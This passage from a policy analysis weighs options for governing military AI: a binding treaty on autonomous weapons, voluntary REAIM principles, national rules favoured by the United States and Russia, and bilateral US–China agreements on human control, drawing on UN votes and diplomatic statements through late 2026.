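Supporters also think that the existing rules are too general. In their 2023 appeal, the UN and the Red Cross warned that without a specific agreement, states can interpret those rules differently (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). For example, one rule forbids weapons that an army cannot direct at a specific military target. The ICRC thinks this rule may already outlaw systems whose behaviour changes through machine learning after launch, but the United States has argued that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be indiscriminate. Many states must review the legality of each new weapon, but each government conducts its own review.

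The ICRC admits that rigorous reviews should already lead to many of the limits it wants. Opponents could therefore argue that a treaty is unnecessary because the law contains those limits anyway. The ICRC answers that governments disagree about what the law contains, and that only a common text would settle the matter. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns. The argument for a common text seems sound, but a treaty written in general terms would leave the same disagreements in place.

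Supporters of binding rules argue that voluntary restraint gives way under military pressure. Armies today mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC sees armies moving away from these practices. Many drones in the war in Ukraine carry AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If the operator has already picked the target, such a drone is not autonomous by the ICRC's definition, though little would have to change to make it so. Russia has reportedly begun using drones that find and strike targets without an operator's final decision, and one killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in Common Dreams' *Rights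 Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*.

These reports suggest that restraint is weakening, but they don't show that a binding promise would hold better. Several parties to the landmine treaty planned to leave it in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. A treaty does at least make withdrawal visible, because a government must give formal notice to leave, whereas it can drop a voluntary policy without telling anyone.

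The last part of the argument is that the most successful weapons bans, according to the ICRC, came before armies had fielded the weapon. States renounced certain exploding bullets in the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration and banned lasers designed to blind people in a 1995 protocol to the CCW. They could comply fully because no army had to give up a weapon it was using. Landmines were already widespread when most states banned them in 1997, and although the number of victims has fallen greatly, the mines have not disappeared.

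However, the ICRC itself says autonomous weapons already exist and are spreading fast, so the blinding laser ban becomes a weaker precedent each year. It fits best for weapons that target people, which campaigners say armies have used only in select instances so far. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warned that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build autonomous weapons, Mother Jones reported. That is a reason to agree on a treaty quickly, but a treaty between governments would have to leave much of the problem to police and export controls.

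### Bans on some weapons, limits on the rest

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended a two-part approach that would not ban every autonomous weapon. Guterres and many governments have since taken it up.

One part of the ICRC's proposal would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they function and what effects they will have. The second is anti-personnel weapons, which are designed or used to target people directly. The ICRC bases the second ban partly on the risk of unlawful killings and partly on ethics, which makes it harder to present as just a clarification of existing law.

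The other part would allow the remaining autonomous weapons under strict conditions:

- **Target:** only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars. A house that snipers are using would not qualify, because recognising its military use depends on context.
- **Place and duration:** a limited area and a limited time, with no civilians or civilian objects present.
- **Scale:** a cap on matters such as the number of attacks one system can carry out.
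- **Supervision:** a person who can monitor the weapon and switch it off in time, as far as feasible. Otherwise the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

The Harpy drone, for example, would meet the condition on targets because it attacks enemy radars, which are military by nature. An army could send it over empty desert for a short period, provided that an operator could call it off or that it destroyed itself if it found nothing. It could not be sent over a city to look for a radar on a rooftop.

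Older treaties contain similar conditions. In 1907 states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other things, each one detects and attacks a single object and can destroy itself. The landmine treaty bans mines that a person sets off but not anti-vehicle mines, much as the ICRC would separate weapons that target people from those that target objects.

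The design is still more restrictive than "not a total ban" suggests. The ICRC considers weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms, likely to be unpredictable, and many armies now want these systems. The requirement that no civilians be present would also rule out most use in cities.

Governments have not accepted the whole design. The draft that experts finished in Geneva in September 2026 does not ban anti-personnel weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had already criticised this omission in the previous version. According to the Latvian site BB.lv, citing the Washington Post, the draft also lost passages on reliability and predictability at the urging of the United States and Russia. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted the anti-personnel ban, but advised governments to accept the existing text and push for improvements once negotiations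 began.

### What the treaty would leave out

The largest omission is decision-support systems. The ICRC's legal paper does not cover them because a person formally chooses the target, so the weapon is not autonomous. Yet these systems play a much larger part in current wars than autonomous weapons do. The Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Mother Jones, and American forces have used it to prioritise targets in Iran. Stop Killer Robots itself cites Gaza and Iran as examples of the harm military AI does to civilians. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have prohibited the targeting software in either war.

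Spoljaric warned the Security Council in November 2026 that decision-support systems could produce, on a large scale, targeting decisions that violate humanitarian law, the Syrian news agency SANA reported. Supporters of a treaty could answer that it need not cover everything to be worth having, and that existing law still binds the officer who approves a strike. But a treaty that regulates only weapons that operate without a human decision could give armies a reason to keep a person in the process as a formality. Whether that person had real control would then matter more than how the treaty defined a weapon.

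The rules would also exclude software that only steers a weapon or locks on to a target a person has chosen. They might not cover police use either. Human Rights Watch wants the text to refer to human rights law, which applies in peacetime as well as in war. Nuclear command systems raise separate questions, which governments have taken up in a different General Assembly resolution.

### The votes and the 2026 deadline

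The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly normally votes on it in December. The figures below show votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, where all three are available.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 in favour | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
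| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | |

The Assembly's first two results come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), and the third comes from the United Nations. The committee figures come from Stop Killer Robots: its report on the 2024 vote, its notice of the 2026 vote, *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

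Support has been very broad throughout but has not really grown, while the opposition has become more important. In December 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them, and China was among the seven that abstained. China had said in 2023 that it would support a treaty once states agreed on a definition and conditions were "ripe", according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

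Voting for one of these resolutions also doesn't necessarily mean supporting a treaty. The 2024 resolution set up informal consultations but left out a mandate to negotiate, which the United States and a few other countries had vigorously opposed. The next resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), asked the CCW's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that favour a binding treaty. By September 2026, 76 states had said they were ready to move to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

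The 2026 deadline was in doubt a few weeks after the joint appeal, when the CCW's members gave their expert group a mandate that lasted until 2026 but did not include treaty negotiations. Meeting the deadline then depended on the CCW's five-yearly review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules, while the United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text.

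The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will develop an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by year's end. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

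Both reactions are reasonable. The 2021 review conference had only told the experts to consider proposals and possible measures, so an instruction to develop an instrument is progress. But the group still decides by consensus, so the states that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can also block a binding text in 2028.

### A treaty without the leading military powers

Supporters could go ahead without the United States, Russia and Israel, but the most serious objection to their plan is that a treaty without them may bind mainly countries that have few such weapons to give up. According to a Newsweek report carried by the Bulgarian site Vesti, the United States argued in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that non-binding rules would avoid creating separate legal regimes that apply only to the states that ratify them.

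Binding rules have somewhat more support among arms-producing countries than the objection implies. France, Germany and Italy, which all have large arms industries, were among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, WGCU reported. Stop Killer Robots notes that the states ready to negotiate include some with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons. A treaty could therefore restrain some significant producers even if the largest did not join.

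Campaigners reply mainly by citing the history of landmines. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines, requiring measures such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stayed active. Most states thought these rules were inadequate. A group of them negotiated outside the UN and in 1997 produced the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. The United States never ratified it, but over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions also went outside the CCW, and concluded their treaty in 2008.

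These cases show that a treaty can influence a government that refuses to join, but only to a limited extent. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. The ICRC concedes that the elimination of mines has been held back because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do. That reluctance is likely to be stronger for autonomous weapons, because the leading powers expect them to become more useful, whereas many armies had come to see mines as replaceable.

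Supporters could negotiate independently, as governments did for the 1997 landmine ban, or use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a negotiating conference. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65. By September 2026, 70 members had backed a move to negotiations, which is enough if those governments are willing to act over American and Russian objections.

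## The case for leaving the rules to states: voluntary principles and existing law

The United States and Russia, whose objections stand in the way of a treaty, both want national governments to decide how their own armies use AI. Supporters of voluntary principles would also leave the decision to governments, but want them to agree publicly on what careful use involves and to help each other achieve it. Russia thinks that existing law is sufficient and that the principles are a Western device. The United States used to lead the work on voluntary principles but has preferred national rules since 2025.

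A state can endorse voluntary principles and also support a treaty. In 2026, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama endorsed the latest REAIM text and proposed treaty negotiations in Geneva. People disagree about whether principles could be enough without a treaty, or could at least bring results sooner.

### The American declaration of 2023

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the first REAIM summit, in February 2023. The declaration is not legally binding, but states that endorse it agree that military AI must comply with the law of armed conflict and that armies should use it within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

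Most of the work the declaration describes would happen inside defence ministries. Governments should ensure that their armed forces adopt the principles and put them into practice, a point that the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, stresses in its commentary. Armies should also be able to switch off a system that starts behaving in unintended ways, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Endorsing states should keep talking, including about how to apply these practices when they export military AI. Exports matter because many armies buy their systems abroad and depend on the seller to know what a system can safely do.

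For a while, the declaration was backed by meetings meant to help states put its ten general measures into practice. In March 2024 the US State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states, by then 54, planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The states' endorsements remain on record.

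### Three summits

The Netherlands started the REAIM summits in 2023 and has run the process with South Korea. Each summit has ended with a non-binding document that governments can endorse.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
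| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 on a later list | No | No |

The figures for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Some press reports say China endorsed neither summit's document, but RSIS lists it among the supporters of the first. China rejected the second mainly because of a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security.

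Of the 85 countries that attended the A Coruña summit, 35 signed the declaration, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's updated list of supporters, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), includes 45 countries. Among them are countries with something at stake, including France, the United Kingdom, Ukraine, which is at war, and Pakistan, which fought India in 2025. Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

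Participants gave two explanations for the fall in support. Tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*, which retells a Reuters report. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised the process, said that some governments were also uncomfortable with endorsing more specific policies. Support could recover if diplomatic relations improve, and it has already risen by ten states. But if governments disliked the detail, they will presumably become more reluctant as the principles come closer to changing what armies do.

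### What the principles involve

The A Coruña text is fairly practical. Under the REAIM principles, an army that buys software to recommend targets would first have its lawyers review whether the software can be used lawfully. Engineers would test it for defined uses, so software validated for finding tanks in open country would not count as validated for a city. Officers would learn its limitations before using it in an operation. The army would keep records throughout and have a procedure for reporting incidents, so that investigators could later work out what the software had recommended and who had approved it.

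Governments that endorse the text accept that states and individuals are responsible, "rather than machines and algorithms", and that decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it. Covering decision-support systems gives the voluntary approach an important advantage over the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons, which would leave them out.

The international part of the principles is much looser. Governments would share information about their policies and legal reviews, hold joint exercises, explore visits to each other's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. All of this is voluntary, and governments may withhold information for national security reasons. The principles do not prohibit any weapon or set a minimum for human involvement. That involvement should be "appropriate" to the context, the system and the risks, so two governments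 could endorse the same wording and give their officers very different amounts of time to check a target.

The text also left out some of the more ambitious ideas. An independent commission set up by the 2023 summit made five core recommendations in September 2025. RSIS found two of them in the A Coruña document, on legal and ethical principles and on national policies that guarantee human responsibility. The missing three were a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. RSIS thinks nuclear powers did not want conditions on their arsenals and governments were wary of paying for new institutions.

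### Why armies might adopt habits before states agree on a treaty

Armies are adopting AI much faster than diplomats are agreeing on rules for it. Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that this gap carries two dangers. In the near term, armies deploy systems under haphazard policies, or none, and cannot learn from each other's mistakes. In the longer term, negotiators may write rules for technology that no longer resembles what armies use. Horowitz and Kahn think that armies mainly want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, as they did with earlier technologies. A forum that helps them do this could influence them while treaty talks continue.

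The argument is persuasive on reliability, because voluntary principles are likely to work best where armies would behave sensibly anyway. A commander has selfish reasons to want tested software and trained operators, since a system that misidentifies vehicles wastes missiles and may hit the commander's own troops. An army can also rewrite its training manuals and purchasing rules without waiting for other governments to ratify anything. The incentive is weaker when care brings a military disadvantage. An extra check for civilians in a building slows down the strike, and an army that is losing a war may skip it.

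The main objection is that a government can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it likes, and the United States is the clearest example. It launched the Political Declaration in 2023. But Just Security reports that the AI strategy its Department of War released in January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". The strategy permits "any lawful use".

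Supporters reply that the process never depended on the great powers. Horowitz and Kahn say that middle-sized powers created REAIM, can continue it, and should not worry too much about how far the United States and China take part. The summits could take over the training and assistance that countries used to get through the Political Declaration. This would help the many armies that buy AI and have little experience testing it, but it would not restrain the two countries that lead in the technology. RSIS also thinks REAIM is still relevant, though in February 2026 it found no sign that anyone would host a fourth summit, and thought that any new one should focus on implementation.

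Horowitz and Kahn do not name an army that has changed its practice because of a REAIM document, so their case rests mostly on incentives. The summits' clearest effect so far has been diplomatic. After Seoul, the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the General Assembly, which in December 2025 adopted a second resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Many more governments will evidently vote to discuss the subject at the UN than will endorse a list of practices for their own armies.

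### Russia's case that existing law is enough

Oleg Postnikov, head of the Russian foreign ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, explained Russia's position in an October interview with Interfax (2026). He said international law applies in full to autonomous weapons and already limits warfare in many ways. He stressed that its requirements are addressed to people, not to weapons systems. On this reasoning, a new weapon does not create a gap in the law, and a commander who must distinguish civilians from combatants when ordering artillery fire must also do so when launching an autonomous drone.

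Postnikov particularly stressed Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon before they adopt it. This lets states apply existing law to technology that its drafters did not foresee. However, the United States, India and Israel never joined the protocol.

He also argued that it is too early to write rules because states have not yet agreed on a definition of "artificial intelligence", and so on what the rules would cover. In his view, they should first analyse the existing law and the technology. This argument has some merit for military AI in general. When Guterres asked states for their views on it, only 31 replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that states have less developed positions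 on the wider subject.

The argument is weaker for autonomous weapons. Postnikov praised the Geneva expert group's report of September 2026, which Russia and the United States had helped to amend, for containing the first working definition of these weapons. He still considered treaty negotiations premature and wanted the group to keep discussing the weapons during the existing treaty's next review cycle, from 2027 to 2031. If Russia's position stayed the same after the experts produced a definition, the lack of one cannot be its main reason for opposing a treaty.

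Postnikov was nearly as critical of voluntary principles as of a ban. He said that calls for an immediate ban usually come from countries without serious work in the field. He also said that "responsible use" relies on subjective criteria and serves to preserve the lead of a small group of Western states. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reported that Alexander Repkin, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in September 2026 that Western governments hold closed summits on responsible use that exclude most developing countries.

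Others share Russia's concern about forums outside the UN. Guterres's 2025 report on military AI recorded the view that such initiatives could fragment international efforts and undermine more inclusive ones. Standards can also favour the countries that write them, since an established arms industry with its own testing centres can meet demanding requirements more cheaply than a newcomer. But Repkin's description of REAIM is exaggerated. More than half the UN's members were absent from A Coruña, yet Ghana, Kenya, Senegal, Ecuador and the Philippines are among the states that endorsed its principles. The United States declined to endorse them, which is hard to explain if they were meant to protect the leading Western power in AI.

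Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vasily Nebenzya, made a more general argument during the Council's debate on maritime security in October 2026. He said that Russia saw no convincing grounds for preventive limits or bans on military AI. Technical progress is neither good nor bad in itself, he argued, and threatens peace only when it falls into the wrong hands, according to a TASS report carried by Mosregtoday. That argument supports keeping weapons from terrorists, but it does not address accidents in which a legitimate army's system behaves unexpectedly. Nebenzya acknowledged part of this problem in November, when he said that new technology must not replace people's critical assessment of its results, as the Russian broadcaster Channel Five reported.

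Russia does accept human control as a principle. Postnikov said that each state decides for itself what form the control takes, and that it need not mean steering the weapon directly. Repkin listed several possible methods:

- making systems more reliable;
- narrowing the types of target;
- limiting how long, where and on what scale a system operates;
- intervening in time and switching it off.

The list is very similar to the conditions that the ICRC wants in a treaty. However, the ICRC wants the conditions to bind everyone, while Russia treats them as options that each government can choose from.

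The most serious objection to Russia's view is that it makes each government the judge of its own conduct, even during a war. Russia has reportedly used drones that attack without an operator's final decision, and under its approach Russia itself would decide whether those drones were under adequate human control. Postnikov answers that the risks depend on whether states observe existing law in good faith. A defender of his position could add that a government willing to break the law of armed conflict would probably break a new treaty too. That argument is reasonable against a treaty that only repeats general duties, but less convincing against specific limits, because it is easier for outsiders to show that a weapon exceeded a fixed time limit than to show that a commander's judgement was unreasonable.

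### What the Russian-sponsored resolution contains

On 24 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The text expressly excludes military use, as the Russian newspapers Vedomosti (2026) and Kommersant reported, although Channel Five presented it as a resolution on the dangers of military AI.

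The draft has 13 paragraphs and concerns support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to 72News (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The main points in press accounts are these:

- The UN should have a central role in discussing AI outside the military field.
- A handful of companies and states should not monopolise the technology.
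- Developing countries should get wider access to it.
- Governments should protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

Nakanune (2026) reported that Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among those in favour of the draft. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

Dmitry Chumakov, another Russian deputy ambassador, said that Western countries had used tricks to delay important decisions. According to the Russian technology site CNews (2026), they particularly resisted the passages on sharing technology and supporting development. These accounts come almost entirely from the Russian side. Chumakov also claimed that most delegations did not believe the opponents' arguments, but the 99 states that voted against or abstained outnumbered the 79 in favour. Vedomosti noted that 140 countries had supported a Chinese resolution in July 2024 that also called for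 giving developing countries more access to AI.

The vote is therefore weak evidence of how states regard Russia's position on military AI, but it does show that Russia can find considerable support when it opposes a technological monopoly, a complaint it also makes against "responsible use". The resolution also fits Russia's wish to discuss civilian AI in the General Assembly and autonomous weapons separately in Geneva, where Russia can block decisions.

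### The American case for national rules

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded for the United States on 23 September 2026, telling the Council that his government would not accept any "globalist scheme of control" over superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. President Donald Trump had proposed the day before that "superintelligence" replace the term "artificial intelligence". Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records Kratsios using very similar language a year earlier, so this was settled policy and not a reaction to the latest incidents.

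Kratsios argued partly on democratic grounds, saying that American representatives would make laws for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. He also appealed to expertise, as the US government had worked with the leading AI companies to test new models, set up centres to coordinate fixes for software weaknesses, and clarified which existing laws it could use against harmful uses of AI. *US totally rejects any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (News, 2026) reported that he wanted other countries to build their own "sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity". The Council and similar bodies could then help governments share best practices without becoming regulators.

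The argument for building national expertise should appeal even to supporters of a treaty. A government without engineers who understand AI cannot judge whether a weapon it is buying meets any standard, binding or voluntary. Expertise also takes years to build, so it makes sense to start before states agree on rules.

Kratsios was speaking mainly about AI companies and their models, but the United States has applied the same reasoning to its armed forces. When it voted against the General Assembly's resolution on military AI in October 2025, after supporting the previous one, it warned of a regime of "centralized control" over a critical technology and over American "warfighters", Just Security reports. It also argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The resolution only arranged three days of informal talks, but the United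 States objected to where such talks might lead. Supporters will therefore find it difficult to win over the United States by proposing something more modest.

The United States and Russia thus reach similar conclusions about new restrictions but disagree about the UN. Russia accepts negotiations there if they include all states and proceed by consensus. Postnikov said that the United States now opposes discussing military AI at the UN, and that the Geneva expert group is almost the only international forum that still seems to interest it. He was describing a rival's policy, but American votes in 2025 support much of what he said.

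Critics see the American position as a way of protecting a lead. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that opposition to international cooperation helps some major powers try to keep their superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony", CNews reported. Trump made that suspicion more plausible when he told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay there. In December 2024, Russia's envoy, Nebenzya, accused the United States of imposing rules on others while exempting itself, according to TASS's *Russia's UN envoy criticizes US for double standards on AI technologies*. That criticism fits the present administration less well, since the administration opposes international rules for other countries too.

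National rules also protect people unevenly, which is a more basic problem. The US government replies that elected leaders and commanders are accountable for how the armed forces use AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on a memorandum from June, describes a chain of command running from the American people through the president to the soldier, in which commanders and agency heads remain answerable for their legal obligations. This language is close to that of the Political Declaration, which suggests that some of the declaration's content has survived in national policy even though the diplomacy around it has not.

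Congress, courts and voters can all hold a government accountable by punishing it for a reckless strike. But civilians in the country under attack do not vote in American elections. This kind of accountability also does not protect people facing an army whose government does not answer to voters or courts. And when two armies' systems react to each other, neither chain of command controls the whole situation. National expertise can reduce the risk from these interactions only if the governments also share information. Kratsios supported sharing information in principle but did not commit the United States to share anything in particular about its forces.

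### India: human responsibility and access to technology

India's position does not fully match any of the others. Its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, told the Council in November 2026 that human judgement must remain central to the use of autonomous weapons and that responsibility for them must always rest with humans, ETV Bharat reported. On this point India sounds much like the governments that endorsed the A Coruña principles, although it has not endorsed them.

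Harish also objected to "technology denial" and to countries using export controls and licensing for strategic advantage. He said developing countries should have a say in how others develop and regulate AI, and should not be mere consumers of it. He supported international cooperation through the UN that took account of national priorities, and called for a larger Security Council with more permanent members. India's vote for the Russian-sponsored resolution is consistent with this concern about access, and does not imply that India agrees with Russia on weapons.

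India's caution extends to the details of the Geneva talks. According to Bruun and colleagues, in 2025 it wanted to define autonomous weapons as systems that perform all three functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Supporters of this definition argued that a looser one might include guided missiles. India also had reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", partly because it was unclear whether armies would need such control at every stage, from design to use. A country can therefore insist on human responsibility and still resist an international text that spells out what this requires.

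India's position involves some tension. Harish called the possible misuse of AI by terrorists a matter of grave concern, and export controls are one of the main ways to keep dangerous technology from them. But the same controls can keep it from a developing country with legitimate military needs. To win India's support, a framework would probably have to offer access to technology along with any restrictions, for example by helping governments test and safely operate the systems they buy. The REAIM principles encourage this kind of assistance but let each government decide how much to give.

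## The case for direct agreements between the United States and China

National rules do not address what happens when two countries' AI systems react to each other in a crisis. Such a crisis would probably be most dangerous between the United States and China, so some analysts want these two governments to first reach agreements on a few specific dangers. General rules for military AI could follow.

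### Why these two countries first

The United States and China have most of the world's AI capability. Nicolas Miailhe wrote in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that the United States holds roughly 75% of global AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States. A rule on frontier models that both governments accepted would cover nearly all of those models.

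They could also harm each other very quickly. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the government under attack might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the interference, according to experts in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The Security Council could hardly meet in that time, and even if it did, either country could veto a resolution.

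Two governments can also negotiate faster than the UN's 193 member states, even when relations between them are poor. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can have a security interest in AI safety talks without trusting China, sharing its frontier models or slowing its own development. The Cold War offers some support for this view, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, while continuing to build missiles.

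The argument is much weaker for autonomous weapons, because a drone that homes in on a radar needs very little of the computing capacity that frontier models depend on. Russia, Ukraine and Israel have also all used military AI in recent wars, and a rule that the United States and China made for themselves would not bind them.

### What the two governments have agreed

Since 2024, American and Chinese leaders have announced several steps on AI, but the two governments' official accounts of them have not always matched.

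| Step | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima: human control over nuclear use | White House account of the meeting | Official summary repeating the point |
| May 2026, Beijing: AI dialogue | No matching statement at first | Foreign ministry announcement |
| September 2026, Washington: AI dialogue and incident channel | White House fact sheet | Official list of outcomes |
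| November 2026, Shenzhen: "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters | No mention in the official summary |
| November 2026, Shenzhen: humans in military decisions | Treasury secretary's television interview | Only a general call by Xi to keep AI under human control |

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping made the 2024 commitment when they met on 16 November on the sidelines of a summit in Peru (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*. The first official US–China talks on AI, held in Switzerland that May, had apparently not dealt with nuclear decisions.

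This is still the firmest commitment of the series, because both governments published it in similar words. But it is a political statement with no treaty behind it and no way to verify compliance. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and leaves out the software that might warn a president of an attack, which some experts consider the greater danger.

Donald Trump returned to office two months later, and the subject came up again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson then said the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that the United States had issued no similar statement.

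By September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House had announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a bilateral communication channel for incidents, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes both items and sets the next exchange for November. According to the list, the two militaries had also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

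The governments had only agreed to create a channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) nor the Chinese summary in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions the channel among the results.

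Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ reported that he did not say what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them. At a separate meeting with Vladimir Putin, the three leaders agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, but he described the understanding in two ways in the same interview, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

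An autonomous drone that picked out and destroyed a single truck could break the first version of the rule but not the second, because destroying one truck is not a major operation. The second version would require almost no change from either army, since generals already decide when to launch major operations. Neither version specifies how much the person must know or do.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The closest passage is in the Chinese summary, in which Xi says that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is a request from Xi rather than an agreement, and it does not mention armed forces.

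### What Sisson and Jiang propose

Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, and Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, suggested terms for a written agreement in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), shortly before the September summit. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and its work helps inform official talks. But neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to The Straits Times.

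Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems, or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Her rule would still allow a president to order such an attack and use AI to carry it out.

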